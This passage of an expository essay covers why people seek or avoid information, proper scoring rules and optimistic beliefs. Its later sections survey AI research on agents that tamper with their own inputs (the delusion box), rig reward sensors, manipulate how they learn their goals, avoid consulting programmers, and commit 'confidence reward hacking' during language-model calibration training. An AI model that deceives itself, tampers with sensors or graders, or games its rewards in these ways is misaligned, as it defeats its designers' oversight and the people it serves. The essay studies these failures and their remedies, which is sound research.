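where the sum covers everything the evidence e might turn out to be. For example, if a test will move her credence from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, she must think the two results equally likely. If she expected the test to raise her credence on average, she should have raised it already.

But the average value of her credence can change, because taking the test is worth

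Σ P(e) · v(P(healthy | e))

to her, and this equals v(p) for every possible test only if v is a straight line. If v is concave, which means that its graph curves downwards as a square root does, the average is lower than v(p) and she avoids evidence. If v is convex, curving upwards as a square does, the average is higher and she seeks evidence. This is the same mathematics that makes someone with a concave utility for money refuse a fair bet, except that she is now betting with her credence.

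Suppose that v(p) is the square root of p. At a credence of 0.5, her present state is worth about 0.71. A test that reveals the truth would move her credence to 1 or 0, with an expected value of 0.5, so she would rather not take it. The weaker test, which moves her to 0.8 or 0.2, has an expected value of about 0.67, so she avoids that too, though she minds it less. If v(p) is p squared instead, her present state is worth 0.25 and the full test still has an expected value of 0.5, so she wants to take it.

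Good's theorem doesn't apply to either patient, because each cares about her credence for its own sake. The patient who avoids the test also differs from Sir Percy, because she would turn it down even if she could never act on the result.

Despite her reluctance, the patient with the square root would take the full test if treatment raised the expected value of taking it by more than 0.21. People also seem more willing to take a test when they can act on the result. In experiments by Yaniv and colleagues, reviewed in *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), between 33% and 47% of people wanted a test for a genetic condition when it had no treatment, and between 80% and 93% did when it had one.

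However, a concave v implies that the patient avoids evidence whatever her present credence, whereas people mostly avoid it when they suspect bad news. The economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler raised this objection in 2006. A curve that is concave at low credences and convex at high ones could explain why someone refuses a full answer only when her prospects look poor. Another explanation is that news draws attention to a subject, so people look for news when they like the subject and avoid it when they don't.

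### Why valuing accuracy is different

A patient who wants to believe the truth cares about how her credence relates to her health. We can't write the value of her credence as just v(p), since a credence of 0.9 that she is healthy is good if she is and bad if she isn't. A scoring rule measures how close a credence is to the truth. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth. If she states a credence c that she is healthy, the penalty is (1 − c)² if she is healthy and c² if she is ill.

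Suppose her actual credence is p. The penalty she expects from stating c is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

She can't change p(1 − p) by choosing which credence c to state, and (c − p)² is zero only when c equals her actual credence p. So she does best to state her actual credence, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If her credence is 0.5, her expected penalty is 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.34 for stating 0.8. Wanting a good score gives her no reason to prefer a more optimistic credence.

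Wanting a good score also makes her seek evidence. With an honest credence p, she expects a score of −p(1 − p), which is convex in p. At p = 0.5 the expected score is −0.25. The test that moves her to 0.8 or 0.2 raises it to −0.16, and the full test raises it to 0.

| Value of the credence | Value now, at 0.5 | Expected value after the full test | Attitude to the test | Credence she would choose now, if she could |
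|---|---|---|---|---|
| √p | 0.71 | 0.5 | Avoids it | 1 |
| p | 0.5 | 0.5 | Indifferent | 1 |
| p² | 0.25 | 0.5 | Seeks it | 1 |
| Accuracy, by the Brier score | −0.25 | 0 | Seeks it | 0.5 |

The patients in the last two rows both value the full test at 0.25, and they agree about the value of every other test. Their utilities, −p(1 − p) and p², differ only by p, and the expected value of p is the same before and after any test. So someone who enjoys feeling sure that she is healthy can be indistinguishable from someone who wants accurate beliefs, as long as she can only gather evidence. They behave differently only if they can acquire a belief without evidence, such as by taking a pill, listening to a flatterer or forgetting unwelcome results.

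An agent that cares about accuracy has an incentive to make the facts more predictable if it can influence them, because the expected penalty p(1 − p) is smaller when p is close to 0 or 1. A gardener who cares only about predicting whether a seedling will flower can make sure she is right by pulling it up. Someone who has to predict a fair coin expects a penalty of 0.25, but if she can weight the coin to land heads 95% of the time, she expects less than 0.05. Her credences match the evidence in both cases, and the harm is in what she does to the world. Rewarding accuracy only about things the agent can't affect would remove this incentive, though it isn't always obvious what those things are.

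Facts can also depend directly on what an agent believes. The philosopher Hilary Greaves described such a case in 2013. Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten will come out with a chance of one half. If she is certain that the child isn't there, all ten will come out. If she believes what she sees, the best she can do is assign a credence of one half to each of the ten coming out, for a total expected Brier penalty of 2.5. If she could deny what she sees, she would be wrong about one child and right about ten, for a penalty of 1. The Brier score is proper only when the facts don't depend on the credence, so in a strange enough situation, even an agent who wants only accuracy can do better by believing something that contradicts the evidence.

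### What people pay to know or not to know

People have preferences about information they can't use. In an experiment reported in *Fantasy and Dread* (Ganguly and Tasoff, 2016), 194 students each had two envelopes containing the results of lotteries, one for $10 and one for $100. They could pay 50 cents to open an envelope at once, or 50 cents to leave it until later. Opening it early did not change what they won.

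| Information | Paid to get it | Paid to avoid or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the $10 lottery | 17.5% | 35.6% |
| Result of the $100 lottery | 42.8% | 24.7% |
| Test for herpes type 1 | 22.7% | 6.7% |
| Test for herpes type 2 | 25.3% | 11.9% |

As the prize grew, people moved from avoiding the result to seeking it, perhaps because $100 is more fun to think about. If a larger prize had only strengthened everyone's existing attitude, the share avoiding the result and the share seeking it should both have risen.

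The last two rows come from an experiment with the same students. All of them had given blood before choosing, according to Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing*, so they weren't paying to avoid having blood drawn. Avoiding or obtaining a test cost $10. Nearly all of them considered herpes type 2 worse than type 1, and more of them paid to avoid the type 2 test. Among those who faced the herpes choice before the lotteries, about 5% paid to avoid the type 1 test and 16% paid to avoid the type 2 test, the threefold difference reported in the abstract of *Fantasy and Dread*. In the whole sample the difference was smaller, and for both types more people paid to be tested than paid not to be.

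Ganguly and Tasoff also measured the students' attitudes to an ambiguous urn. Students one standard deviation more tolerant of ambiguity had a little under half the odds of paying to avoid the type 2 test. This fits the idea that ambiguity-averse students dislike dwelling on unpleasant questions. If they had a general dislike of not knowing, they should have wanted the test more than the others did. The evidence is tentative because only about 23 students avoided that test, and the link was not statistically significant among those who faced the herpes choice first.

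The same person can be curious about a piece of information and also want to avoid it. In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly gave 498 people an easy or a hard test of how well they recognised emotions in faces. Each person then saw two possible scores, one of which was theirs, and could find out which by doing three minutes of boring unpaid work. Of those who took the easy test, 58.5% did the work, compared with 43.7% of those who took the hard one. Bad news put many people off, though some still worked to hear it. When both possible scores were above average, 60.4% did the work, compared with 38.7% when both were below average.

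In another of these experiments, people who had failed to solve a picture puzzle, and so had already lost a $2 bonus, could click a button to see the answer. Of 475 people, 93% clicked at least once. They clicked an average of 5.7 times when failing that puzzle alone had usually lost them the bonus, and 4.3 times otherwise. Golman and colleagues model this curiosity as a wish to reduce entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all the possible answers are equally likely. Evidence never increases expected entropy, so curiosity by itself can only make people seek answers (its value is convex, in the terms used above).

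Avoiding an answer doesn't always bring the comfort people hope for. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein describe a study by Smith and colleagues (2009), who followed people after operations that diverted their bowels. Those who knew the change was permanent became steadily happier until they were about as happy as anyone else, while those who might have it reversed became more miserable. So someone may avoid a test because she wrongly expects certainty to be worse than doubt. Her choice then reflects her forecast of how she will feel as well as her preference.

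### Chosen optimism

The patients in these models can choose what evidence to gather, but not what to conclude from it. Golman and Loewenstein (2014) state this restriction explicitly in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*. In their model, people have preferences about their beliefs, but Bayesian inference determines those beliefs once they have the information. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) drop the restriction in *Optimal Expectations* and ask which beliefs would make a person happiest over her whole life.

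In their model, people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. An investor who overestimates her chances therefore has a happier wait, but she also invests badly. With two periods, her well-being is the average of

- the utility she expects while waiting, according to her own beliefs, and
- the utility she can really expect, given the true probabilities and the investment she has made.

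The beliefs that maximise this average are almost always too optimistic, because the gain from a small bias is proportional to its size, while the harm is proportional to its square. For example, an investor who already has the best portfolio loses almost nothing by changing it slightly.

Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5, and that an agent with credence c in success gains 0.1 × c from pleasant anticipation but loses (c − 0.5)² through poor decisions. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.51 gains 0.001 and loses 0.0001. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 gains and loses the same amount, 0.01. The best credence is 0.55. The loss here equals the extra expected penalty under the Brier score, so an agent that values accuracy does best with an inaccurate credence if it also has even a slight preference for good news.

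Brunnermeier and Parker apply the model to a market with a risky asset that, at a price of 1, gains 20% with a probability of 0.75 and loses 60% otherwise. This is a fair bet, so a cautious investor with accurate beliefs would not take it. When all investors have the beliefs best for their well-being, the price settles at 0.986. At that price, 78% of them overestimate the probability of a gain as 0.82 and buy the asset, while the other 22% underestimate it as 0.38 and bet against it.

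Brunnermeier and Parker call their model's solution "optimal expectations", but they treat the process that forms these beliefs as subconscious. Their investor doesn't know that her beliefs are biased, and she can't work out the true probabilities from the model. If she could, she would have trouble keeping the pleasant belief. Her beliefs are limited in other ways too. For example, she can be too hopeful about a lottery ticket, but she can't believe that she will win without one.

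This agent is a problem for the permissive view. She updates her optimistic prior by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility at every step, so her preferences and credences are coherent. Someone who thinks rationality is only coherence therefore cannot fault her. The objection has to be that her beliefs come from what would be nice rather than from her evidence.

There is some evidence of people like her. Oster and colleagues (2013) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, many of whom never take the genetic test. Those who hadn't taken it made much the same life decisions as people who knew they didn't carry the disease, and quite different ones from people who knew they did. This looks like optimism, but Golman and Loewenstein suggest that people may avoid the test so as not to dwell on the disease, without believing they are safe.

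### A test for harmless preferences

Whether a preference about credences gives the agent a reason to believe against the evidence is only a partial test of whether the preference is harmless. The test would count the preference of Brunnermeier and Parker's optimist as harmful and that of most people who simply want the truth as harmless, but it doesn't classify the other cases well.

The patient with the square root passes this test if she can't choose her beliefs. She believes exactly what her evidence supports, but she avoids getting more evidence. That can seriously harm her and other people. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had been tested never went back for the result, and nearly a quarter of these said they were afraid of it. So the test needs a second condition, that the preference gives no reason to avoid evidence.

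Even with that addition, the verdict depends on what the agent can do. A patient who values her credence at exactly p never avoids evidence, and if only evidence can change her credence, she can't act on her wish for a higher one. But if she is offered a pill that makes people feel healthy, she will take it. People can achieve a weaker effect by reading bad news less carefully, doubting its source or letting themselves forget it. Artificial agents that can alter their own inputs may be able to achieve a stronger one. A preference that is harmless in one agent may therefore be dangerous in another that differs only in its abilities.

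Valuing accuracy works better than the alternatives, but the cases of the gardener and Emily show that it isn't always safe. It seems best to treat the test as a warning sign and to ask, for any preference about credences, what the agent would do if it could choose its beliefs, its evidence or the facts.

Failing the test doesn't make a preference irrational. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein regard the pleasure and pain people get from their beliefs as a legitimate part of their welfare. This is hard to deny when someone declines screening for an untreatable disease. She gives up some knowledge to keep her peace of mind, and it would take a strong argument to show that she has made a mistake. The case would be different if she had children to plan for, because the knowledge would then be useful.

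The test helps with Ellsberg's urns because it separates two people who both say they like to know their odds. One wants to know what Urn I contains, so she would pay to count the balls and would have no use for a made-up number. The other only wants to feel sure, so a made-up number would please her as much as a real count.

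## AI systems whose goals refer to their own beliefs

A person who only wants to feel sure can't easily make themselves believe a made-up number, but an artificial agent may be able to alter its own sensors or memory. Designers often define such an agent's goal by what it observes, predicts or knows. Since about 2011, researchers have studied which of these goals an agent would satisfy by deceiving itself. The first results covered idealised agents with unlimited computing power, but related problems now arise when developers train language models to state how confident they are.

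### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a device that sits between an agent and the rest of its environment. Everything the agent observes passes through this "delusion box", which the agent can program to replace any observation with another. The box stands for any way an agent could tamper with its own inputs. They asked what four agents with different goals would do with it.

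| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | A reward number that arrives with its observations | Reports the highest reward |
| Goal seeker | Observations showing that it has reached a goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction seeker | Correctly predicting its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | Ruling out possible environments | Mostly leaves it alone |

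For the reinforcement learner, let rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose its credence that the box exists is q, and that it would expect a reward of r per step if the box existed and it didn't use it. Using the box is worth at least q. Leaving it alone is worth at most

q · r + (1 − q),

even if the agent would get the full reward in every environment without a box. Using the box is therefore better once q is above 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r is one half. The agent can raise q by experimenting.

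The prediction seeker resembles the gardener who pulls up a seedling to be right about whether it will flower. The knowledge seeker differs because it learns only from observations it couldn't predict. Suppose it considers eight environments equally likely, and each observation that bypasses the box rules out half of those that remain. After three observations, it knows which environment it is in. If it had instead programmed the box to show three zeros, it would still have eight candidates, because it already knew what it would see.

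Ring and Orseau give arguments rather than full proofs, and they claim only that an ideal knowledge seeker won't consistently use the box. They describe it as the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. This success is modest, because the agent's goal doesn't include anything people want, and a destructive experiment can be very informative.

They also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's program. The box guarantees the reinforcement learner the highest reward for as long as its program is intact, so under certain conditions the learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. An agent that deceives itself may therefore still be active and cause harm.

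### Curiosity and random noise

Practical systems use a simpler form of knowledge seeking. A curiosity reward gives a learning agent a bonus for reaching situations it can't yet predict, so that it explores even when its task gives no reward for a long time. The bonus is often the agent's prediction error. As the agent learns one part of a maze, its error there falls and it moves on to unfamiliar rooms.

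A screen of random static never becomes predictable. If each pixel is equally likely to be black or white, the best forecast is one half, and the squared error stays at 0.25 however long an agent watches. If the agent is rewarded for its prediction errors, it will get the most reward from watching the screen once everything else is familiar. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a simulated television in a maze and let such an agent change the channel. The agent learned to reach its goal much more slowly than it did without the television.

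A better bonus is information gain, the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. Suppose an agent can watch repeated draws, with replacement, from either of Ellsberg's two urns. At first its error is 0.25 for both. If Urn I holds 80 red balls in 100, the error there eventually falls to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so an agent rewarded for errors ends up watching Urn II. An agent rewarded for information gain watches Urn I until it knows the mixture, and gets no bonus from Urn II, whose mixture it already knows. This agent seeks ambiguity, which people usually avoid, though it is choosing what to watch rather than what to bet on.

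Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker is also vulnerable to noise. It assumes that its environment is a deterministic program, so each toss of a fair coin seems to rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. In 2013 Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter published a version that values information gain and is designed for random environments.

### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference, a theory of brains and behaviour developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, puts curiosity and preferences into one formula. The designer expresses the agent's preferences as a probability distribution P over observations, with high probability on those the agent should prefer, instead of giving it a separate utility function as Savage does. The agent then acts to make its observations match P. Formally, P is both the agent's expectation about what it will observe and its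 goal, and the logarithm of P(o) serves as the utility of observation o.

In a common version, the agent chooses the plan with the lowest value of

G = Σ Q(o) · ln [Q(o)/P(o)] + N,

where Q(o) is its forecast of observation o under the plan. N measures how noisily its observations reflect the state of the world. (The theory calls N "ambiguity", but this has nothing to do with unknown chances in Ellsberg's sense.)

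An agent of this kind can have a reason to use a delusion box. Suppose a robot has P(warm) = 0.9 and P(cold) = 0.1 for the readings of its thermometer, which is perfectly reliable. The robot can't heat the room, and thinks the room is equally likely to be warm or cold. If it takes an honest reading, G is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

If the robot holds the thermometer against its own warm motor, the reading is certain to be "warm", and G falls to ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. The robot therefore prefers the false reading. In some versions of the theory, the preference is about hidden states, such as the temperature of the room, so heating the thermometer doesn't help.

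The double role of P also creates a problem for learning. If the robot revised P as it would an ordinary belief, it would come to prefer the cold after a month in a cold store. The designer has to prevent new evidence from changing the part of the model that expresses the goal, while still letting it change the rest.

### Utility defined on a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proposed defining an agent's goal in terms of its environment rather than its observations. His agent first infers a model of the environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. He compares this to caring about his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He would avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they were.

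In one of his examples, the world has three hidden switches, and the agent can see two of them. It scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. The switches follow a nearly regular pattern, with a 1% chance of disruption at each step, so the agent needs fresh observations to keep track. It could replace its observations with anything it liked, but it doesn't, because its model predicts that this would make its guesses worse.

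The agent wants accurate information here because it is useful, as in Good's theorem, not for its own sake. If the pattern had no disruptions, an agent that had learned it would have no further reason to look. Hibbard acknowledges that he shows this by example and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents.

The proposal also depends on matching the goal to something in the agent's learned model. For the goal "John Smith is healthy", the model must contain parts that correspond to John Smith and to his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. A wrong model can be worse, because the agent then sincerely pursues the wrong thing. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself.

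### An agent that is unsure of its goal

If designers can't write down the goal, they can have the agent learn it from evidence such as rewards or human instructions. The agent then has credences about what it should want, and may have a reason to influence those credences. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates this with a chess program that considers two possible goals and can either keep the game in a neutral position or lose.

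| | Goal 1: avoid losing (credence 2/3) | Goal 2: lose (credence 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral position | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | −1 | 1 |

On its present credences, losing has an expected utility of

2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3,

so it should stay in the neutral position. But suppose it can also make its reward sensor always report 1. If it loses and the sensor reports 1, the evidence fits only the second goal. A program that learns its goal from the reported reward, and values its actions by the goal it will then hold, expects a utility of 1 from losing with a rigged sensor. It therefore loses on purpose.

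Everitt and Hutter remove the incentive by restricting what the program may do. It may take an action only if, in every state that could result, it predicts each reward reading with the same probability that its credences about the goals imply. After a loss, those credences imply a reading of 1 with probability 1/3. The rigged sensor would give that reading with certainty, so the program may not rig it. For every goal u and possible resulting state s, the restriction guarantees that

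C(u) = Σ P(r | s) · C(u | s, r),

where C is the program's credence about its goal and the sum covers the possible readings r. The program can still learn its goal, but it can't expect to push its credence in a chosen direction. A patient's credence that she is healthy obeys the same rule when she expects an honest test.

With this method, designers needn't list every way of tampering with a sensor. In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with a falsely high reward, while under most settings the restriction left only states with accurate sensors available. However, the result covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and the restriction can permit some tampering. If the program gave each goal a credence of one half, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would leave the probabilities of the readings unchanged after a loss, but would cause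 the program to learn the wrong goal.

The equation is a version of a principle that *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) calls conservation of expected ethics. In the paper's example, an agent is split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and can make one cake or cause three deaths. It knows that if it asks its programmer, it will learn that cakes are right, make one and get a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it can cause three deaths for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The principle rules this out by requiring an agent to already hold any values it knows it would learn.

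A more difficult case combines facts with values. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Without further information about its goal, it makes three of the easier thing and expects a value of 1.5, since each goal is equally likely to be the right one. If someone is going to tell it that the harder thing is the right one, it expects only 1, so it would rather not be told. Its average credence in each goal is still one half, so the equation holds despite the problem. Armstrong therefore requires the principle to hold given any fact the agent might know, though he concedes that this may be too strong to be useful.

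An agent that satisfies the stronger requirement does not want to know its own values as an end in itself. Armstrong thinks it may be wise to give an agent this desire, at least early on, but warns that it would inevitably make the agent avoid some evidence about its values. For example, once several people had agreed about its values, the agent might avoid someone likely to disagree, because the disagreement would make it less sure of them.

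### Learning a goal while pursuing it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to agents that learn a goal while acting on it. It calls a learning process unriggable if nothing the agent does changes the expected result, and uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but can't alter.

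An unriggable process can still have very bad results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it wants its opponent to win, without changing which colour it will play. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the expected result of the process is unchanged. But the agent reverses the goal, because losing a game deliberately is much easier than winning one.

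They tested such agents in a small grid where a child learns from its parents whether to be a banker or a doctor. Collecting the money earns 10 if the right career is banking, collecting a stethoscope earns 1 if it is medicine, and every other step subtracts 0.1. An ordinary learner adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. A counterfactual learner uses the answer its mother would have given if it had gone straight to her. The scores below treat the mother's answer as correct.

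| What the parents would answer | What the ordinary learner does | Its score | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks its father, who is nearer, and obeys | 2.45 | 5.0 |
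| Both give the same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks its father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first two cases, the learner already knows what each parent would say. In the first case, it loses 0.4 by walking to its mother to hear the answer it wants, although going straight to the money would be better whichever career was right. In the second case, it avoids asking and values its own plan at 4.9 because it still gives banking a credence of one half.

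The counterfactual method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to pursue the goal that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can forge a message, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what the envelope would have held. The practical drawback is that designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking", because a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable.

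### Grading that rewards guessing

Unlike the agents in these theories, a language model doesn't come with explicit credences, but developers can prompt it to state its confidence and reward it according to the answer. They have a reason to do so, because common ways of grading models don't reward models for expressing uncertainty.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models state falsehoods confidently partly because training and evaluation favour guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess's expected score equals its probability of being right, so even a guess with a 1% chance scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for false statements.

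Most benchmarks grade answers as either right or wrong, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). The only exception it reports is WildBench, which rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even under WildBench's guidelines, "I don't know" seems to score lower than a fair answer with minor errors.

Kalai and colleagues' alternative is to announce a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A guess is then worth

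p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A proper scoring rule can reward a model for stating exactly how confident it is. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score to train the confidence a model states in an answer it has already given, and *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a form of the Brier score for the same purpose. Neither score by itself gives a model an incentive to find better answers.

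Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore added the Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer. A model that states its actual probability p of being right expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

so it does best to be honest about its confidence and to give the answer most likely to be correct. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining several passages. With the ordinary reward it answered 63.0% correctly, and with the combined reward 62.1%. The average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

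The first of these gaps matches that of a model that claimed certainty every time and was right 63% of the time, which would be exactly 0.37. On six other sets of questions, the model trained with the ordinary reward was right 53.9% of the time and had a gap of 0.46, which again matches constant certainty. The combined reward reduced that gap to 0.21, so even this model's confidence was unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. The untrained model had a gap of 0.40, so the ordinary reward somewhat worsened overconfidence that already existed. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on the combined method and repeats the claim that rewarding only correctness encourages guessing.

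The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Suppose a model's best guess has a 40% chance of being right. The model can give that guess with a confidence of 0.4, or deliberately give a wrong answer with a confidence near zero.

| Reward | Expected reward for the best guess | Expected reward for a deliberate error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier score alone | −0.24 | 0 |
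| 1 if correct, plus the Brier score | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 if correct, plus twice the Brier score | −0.08 | 0 |
| 1 if correct, plus the logarithmic score | −0.27 | 0 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call the deliberate error "confidence reward hacking". They prove that a smooth reward encouraging honest confidence is safe from it exactly when a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at confidence near zero. Doubling the Brier score fails this test, because at zero confidence a correct answer earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0. In their experiments on reading and mathematics questions, models trained with unsafe rewards could start hacking on some questions, while models trained with safe rewards were resistant to it.

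Tan and colleagues also show that, apart from fixed bonuses, the safe rewards are equivalent to averaging Kalai and colleagues' scores over many thresholds. Stating 70% confidence is like agreeing to answer when the threshold is below 70% and abstain otherwise. Damani and colleagues' reward is the average when thresholds t have density 2(1 − t), which gives low thresholds more weight. Other weightings penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and in Tan and colleagues' experiments the trained models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

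All these rewards apply to what a model states, so training with them doesn't guarantee that its internal credence matches or that it values accuracy. They also rely on an answer key that the model can't change. A model that could make the grader mark every answer correct would earn the maximum under Damani and colleagues' reward by always claiming certainty, much as the reinforcement learner gets maximum reward by using the delusion box.

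## Whether beliefs can be separated from values in observed choices

Developers have no answer key for what people want, so a system that acts on someone's behalf has to infer her goals from what she chooses, says or approves of. This is called preference learning. One of its main methods is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and searches for a goal that would explain it. But people's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their goals, and many combinations of the two lead to the same choices.

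A program that only predicts or copies a person's choices doesn't need to separate her beliefs from her values. The separation matters when the program has better information than she does. The program should then use that information to serve her values, which requires determining how much her beliefs influenced her choices.

### The same insurance for different reasons

Ruth and Carla are neighbours on a street by a river. Ruth believes there is a 10% chance that the street will flood this year, and an extra dollar is worth the same to her whether it floods or not. Carla believes the chance is 20%, but after a flood she would move in with her daughter and need less money, so an extra dollar would be worth 4/9 as much to her as it would without a flood.

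Suppose an insurer sells small units of cover that each pay $1 after a flood. Ruth will pay up to 10 cents for one. For Carla, the payout has an expected value of 0.2 × 4/9, or about 0.089. She pays the premium whether or not the street floods, so each dollar of premium has an expected value to her of 0.2 × 4/9 + 0.8, or about 0.889. The most she will pay is therefore 0.089/0.889, or 10 cents, the same as Ruth.

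No other bet on the flood would tell the two women apart. Let u_s be an agent's utility for outcomes in state s, so that the expected utility of an act f is

Σ p(s) · u_s(f(s)).

Now choose any positive number k(s) for each state. Multiply the state's probability by k(s), divide its utility by k(s), and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

p′(s) = k(s) · p(s) / K and u′_s = u_s / k(s), where K = Σ k(s) · p(s).

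In each state the two factors cancel, so

Σ p′(s) · u′_s(f(s)) = (1/K) · Σ p(s) · u_s(f(s)).

This divides the expected utility of every act by the same number, K, so their ranking doesn't change. Setting k at 2 for a flood and 8/9 for no flood makes K equal to 1 and converts Ruth's beliefs and values into Carla's. The choice depends on how much an extra dollar is worth in each state, not on how terrible the flood would be, because insurance can't prevent the flood.

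Savage's method of inferring probabilities from bets would give both Carla and Ruth a credence of 10%, because it assumes that an outcome is equally good in every state. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes a case in which that assumption is hard to accept. A woman has a credence of 10% that her husband will recover from an illness. Money may be worth much more or much less to her if he dies, so an observer can't infer her credence from her bets on his recovery. An earlier version of the same paper, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), points out that the problem remains even when someone's choices fit a utility that is the same in every state. Carla's choices fit Ruth's utility, which is the same in every state, even though Carla's own utility is different.

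Suppose now that a system buys insurance for one of the women, keeps what it takes to be her values and replaces her credence with its own estimate. The most it should pay for a unit of cover depends on which woman it is working for:

| System's estimate of the chance of a flood | Most it should pay for Ruth | Most it should pay for Carla |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 cents | 2.3 cents |
| 10% | 10 cents | 4.7 cents |
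| 20% | 20 cents | 10 cents |

If the chance is 20% and the price is 15 cents, Ruth and Carla would both turn down the cover. The system should still buy it for Ruth, because she refuses it as a result of underestimating the risk, but not for Carla, who already estimates the risk correctly.

*Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft paper, argues that two descriptions of an agent can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, and applies this to utilities that depend on the state. Although someone who thinks that beliefs and utilities only summarise choices might say that there is no real difference between the two women, the insurance example supports the paper's view, since the women would want different things from a well-informed agent.

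### Two kinds of caution about an urn

Utilities that depend on the state can't explain Ellsberg's choices, because an agent who has them still obeys the sure-thing principle. A dollar is also presumably worth the same whichever colour comes up. But ambiguity adds another way for different beliefs to produce the same choices, as with the subject in the portfolio experiment whose purchases fitted two descriptions.

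Suppose that Sir Percy thinks the share of red balls in Urn I is between 0.4 and 0.6, and follows the maxmin rule. Hugo thinks the share could be anything from 0 to 1. He follows the alpha-maxmin rule, with a weight of 0.6 on the worst case and 0.4 on the best. Sir Percy values a bet on either colour at 0.4, and so does Hugo:

0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.4.

The match holds for every bet on the urn. If a bet has utility x when the less profitable colour comes up and y when the other does, each man values it at 0.6x + 0.4y. An observer could therefore describe either man as moderately ignorant and fully cautious, or as totally ignorant and only partly cautious.

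Many other descriptions fit too. If a person's range runs from ½ − d to ½ + d, and a is the weight on the worst case, a bet on either colour is worth

½ − d · (2a − 1).

The bets reveal only the product d · (2a − 1), which is 0.1 for both men. A range from 0.3 to 0.7 with a weight of 0.75 on the worst case also gives 0.1.

Now suppose a system has found records showing that Urn I holds between 45 and 75 red balls out of 100. It has to choose between a bet on red from Urn I and a bet on red from an urn with exactly 50 red balls. If it applies Sir Percy's attitude to its own information, Urn I is worth 0.45 and it should choose the known urn. If it applies Hugo's, Urn I is worth

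0.6 · 0.45 + 0.4 · 0.75 = 0.57,

and it should choose Urn I. The difference would disappear if the system had counted the balls, but outside the laboratory a system will often know more than the person it serves without knowing the exact chances.

### When people may also make mistakes

These examples assume that everyone follows some rule correctly, but real people also make errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about someone whose rationality is unknown. They describe the person by a goal, which they call a reward function, and a "planner", which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all her biases, false beliefs and lapses of attention. A planner and a goal are compatible with her behaviour if the planner, given that goal, would produce it.

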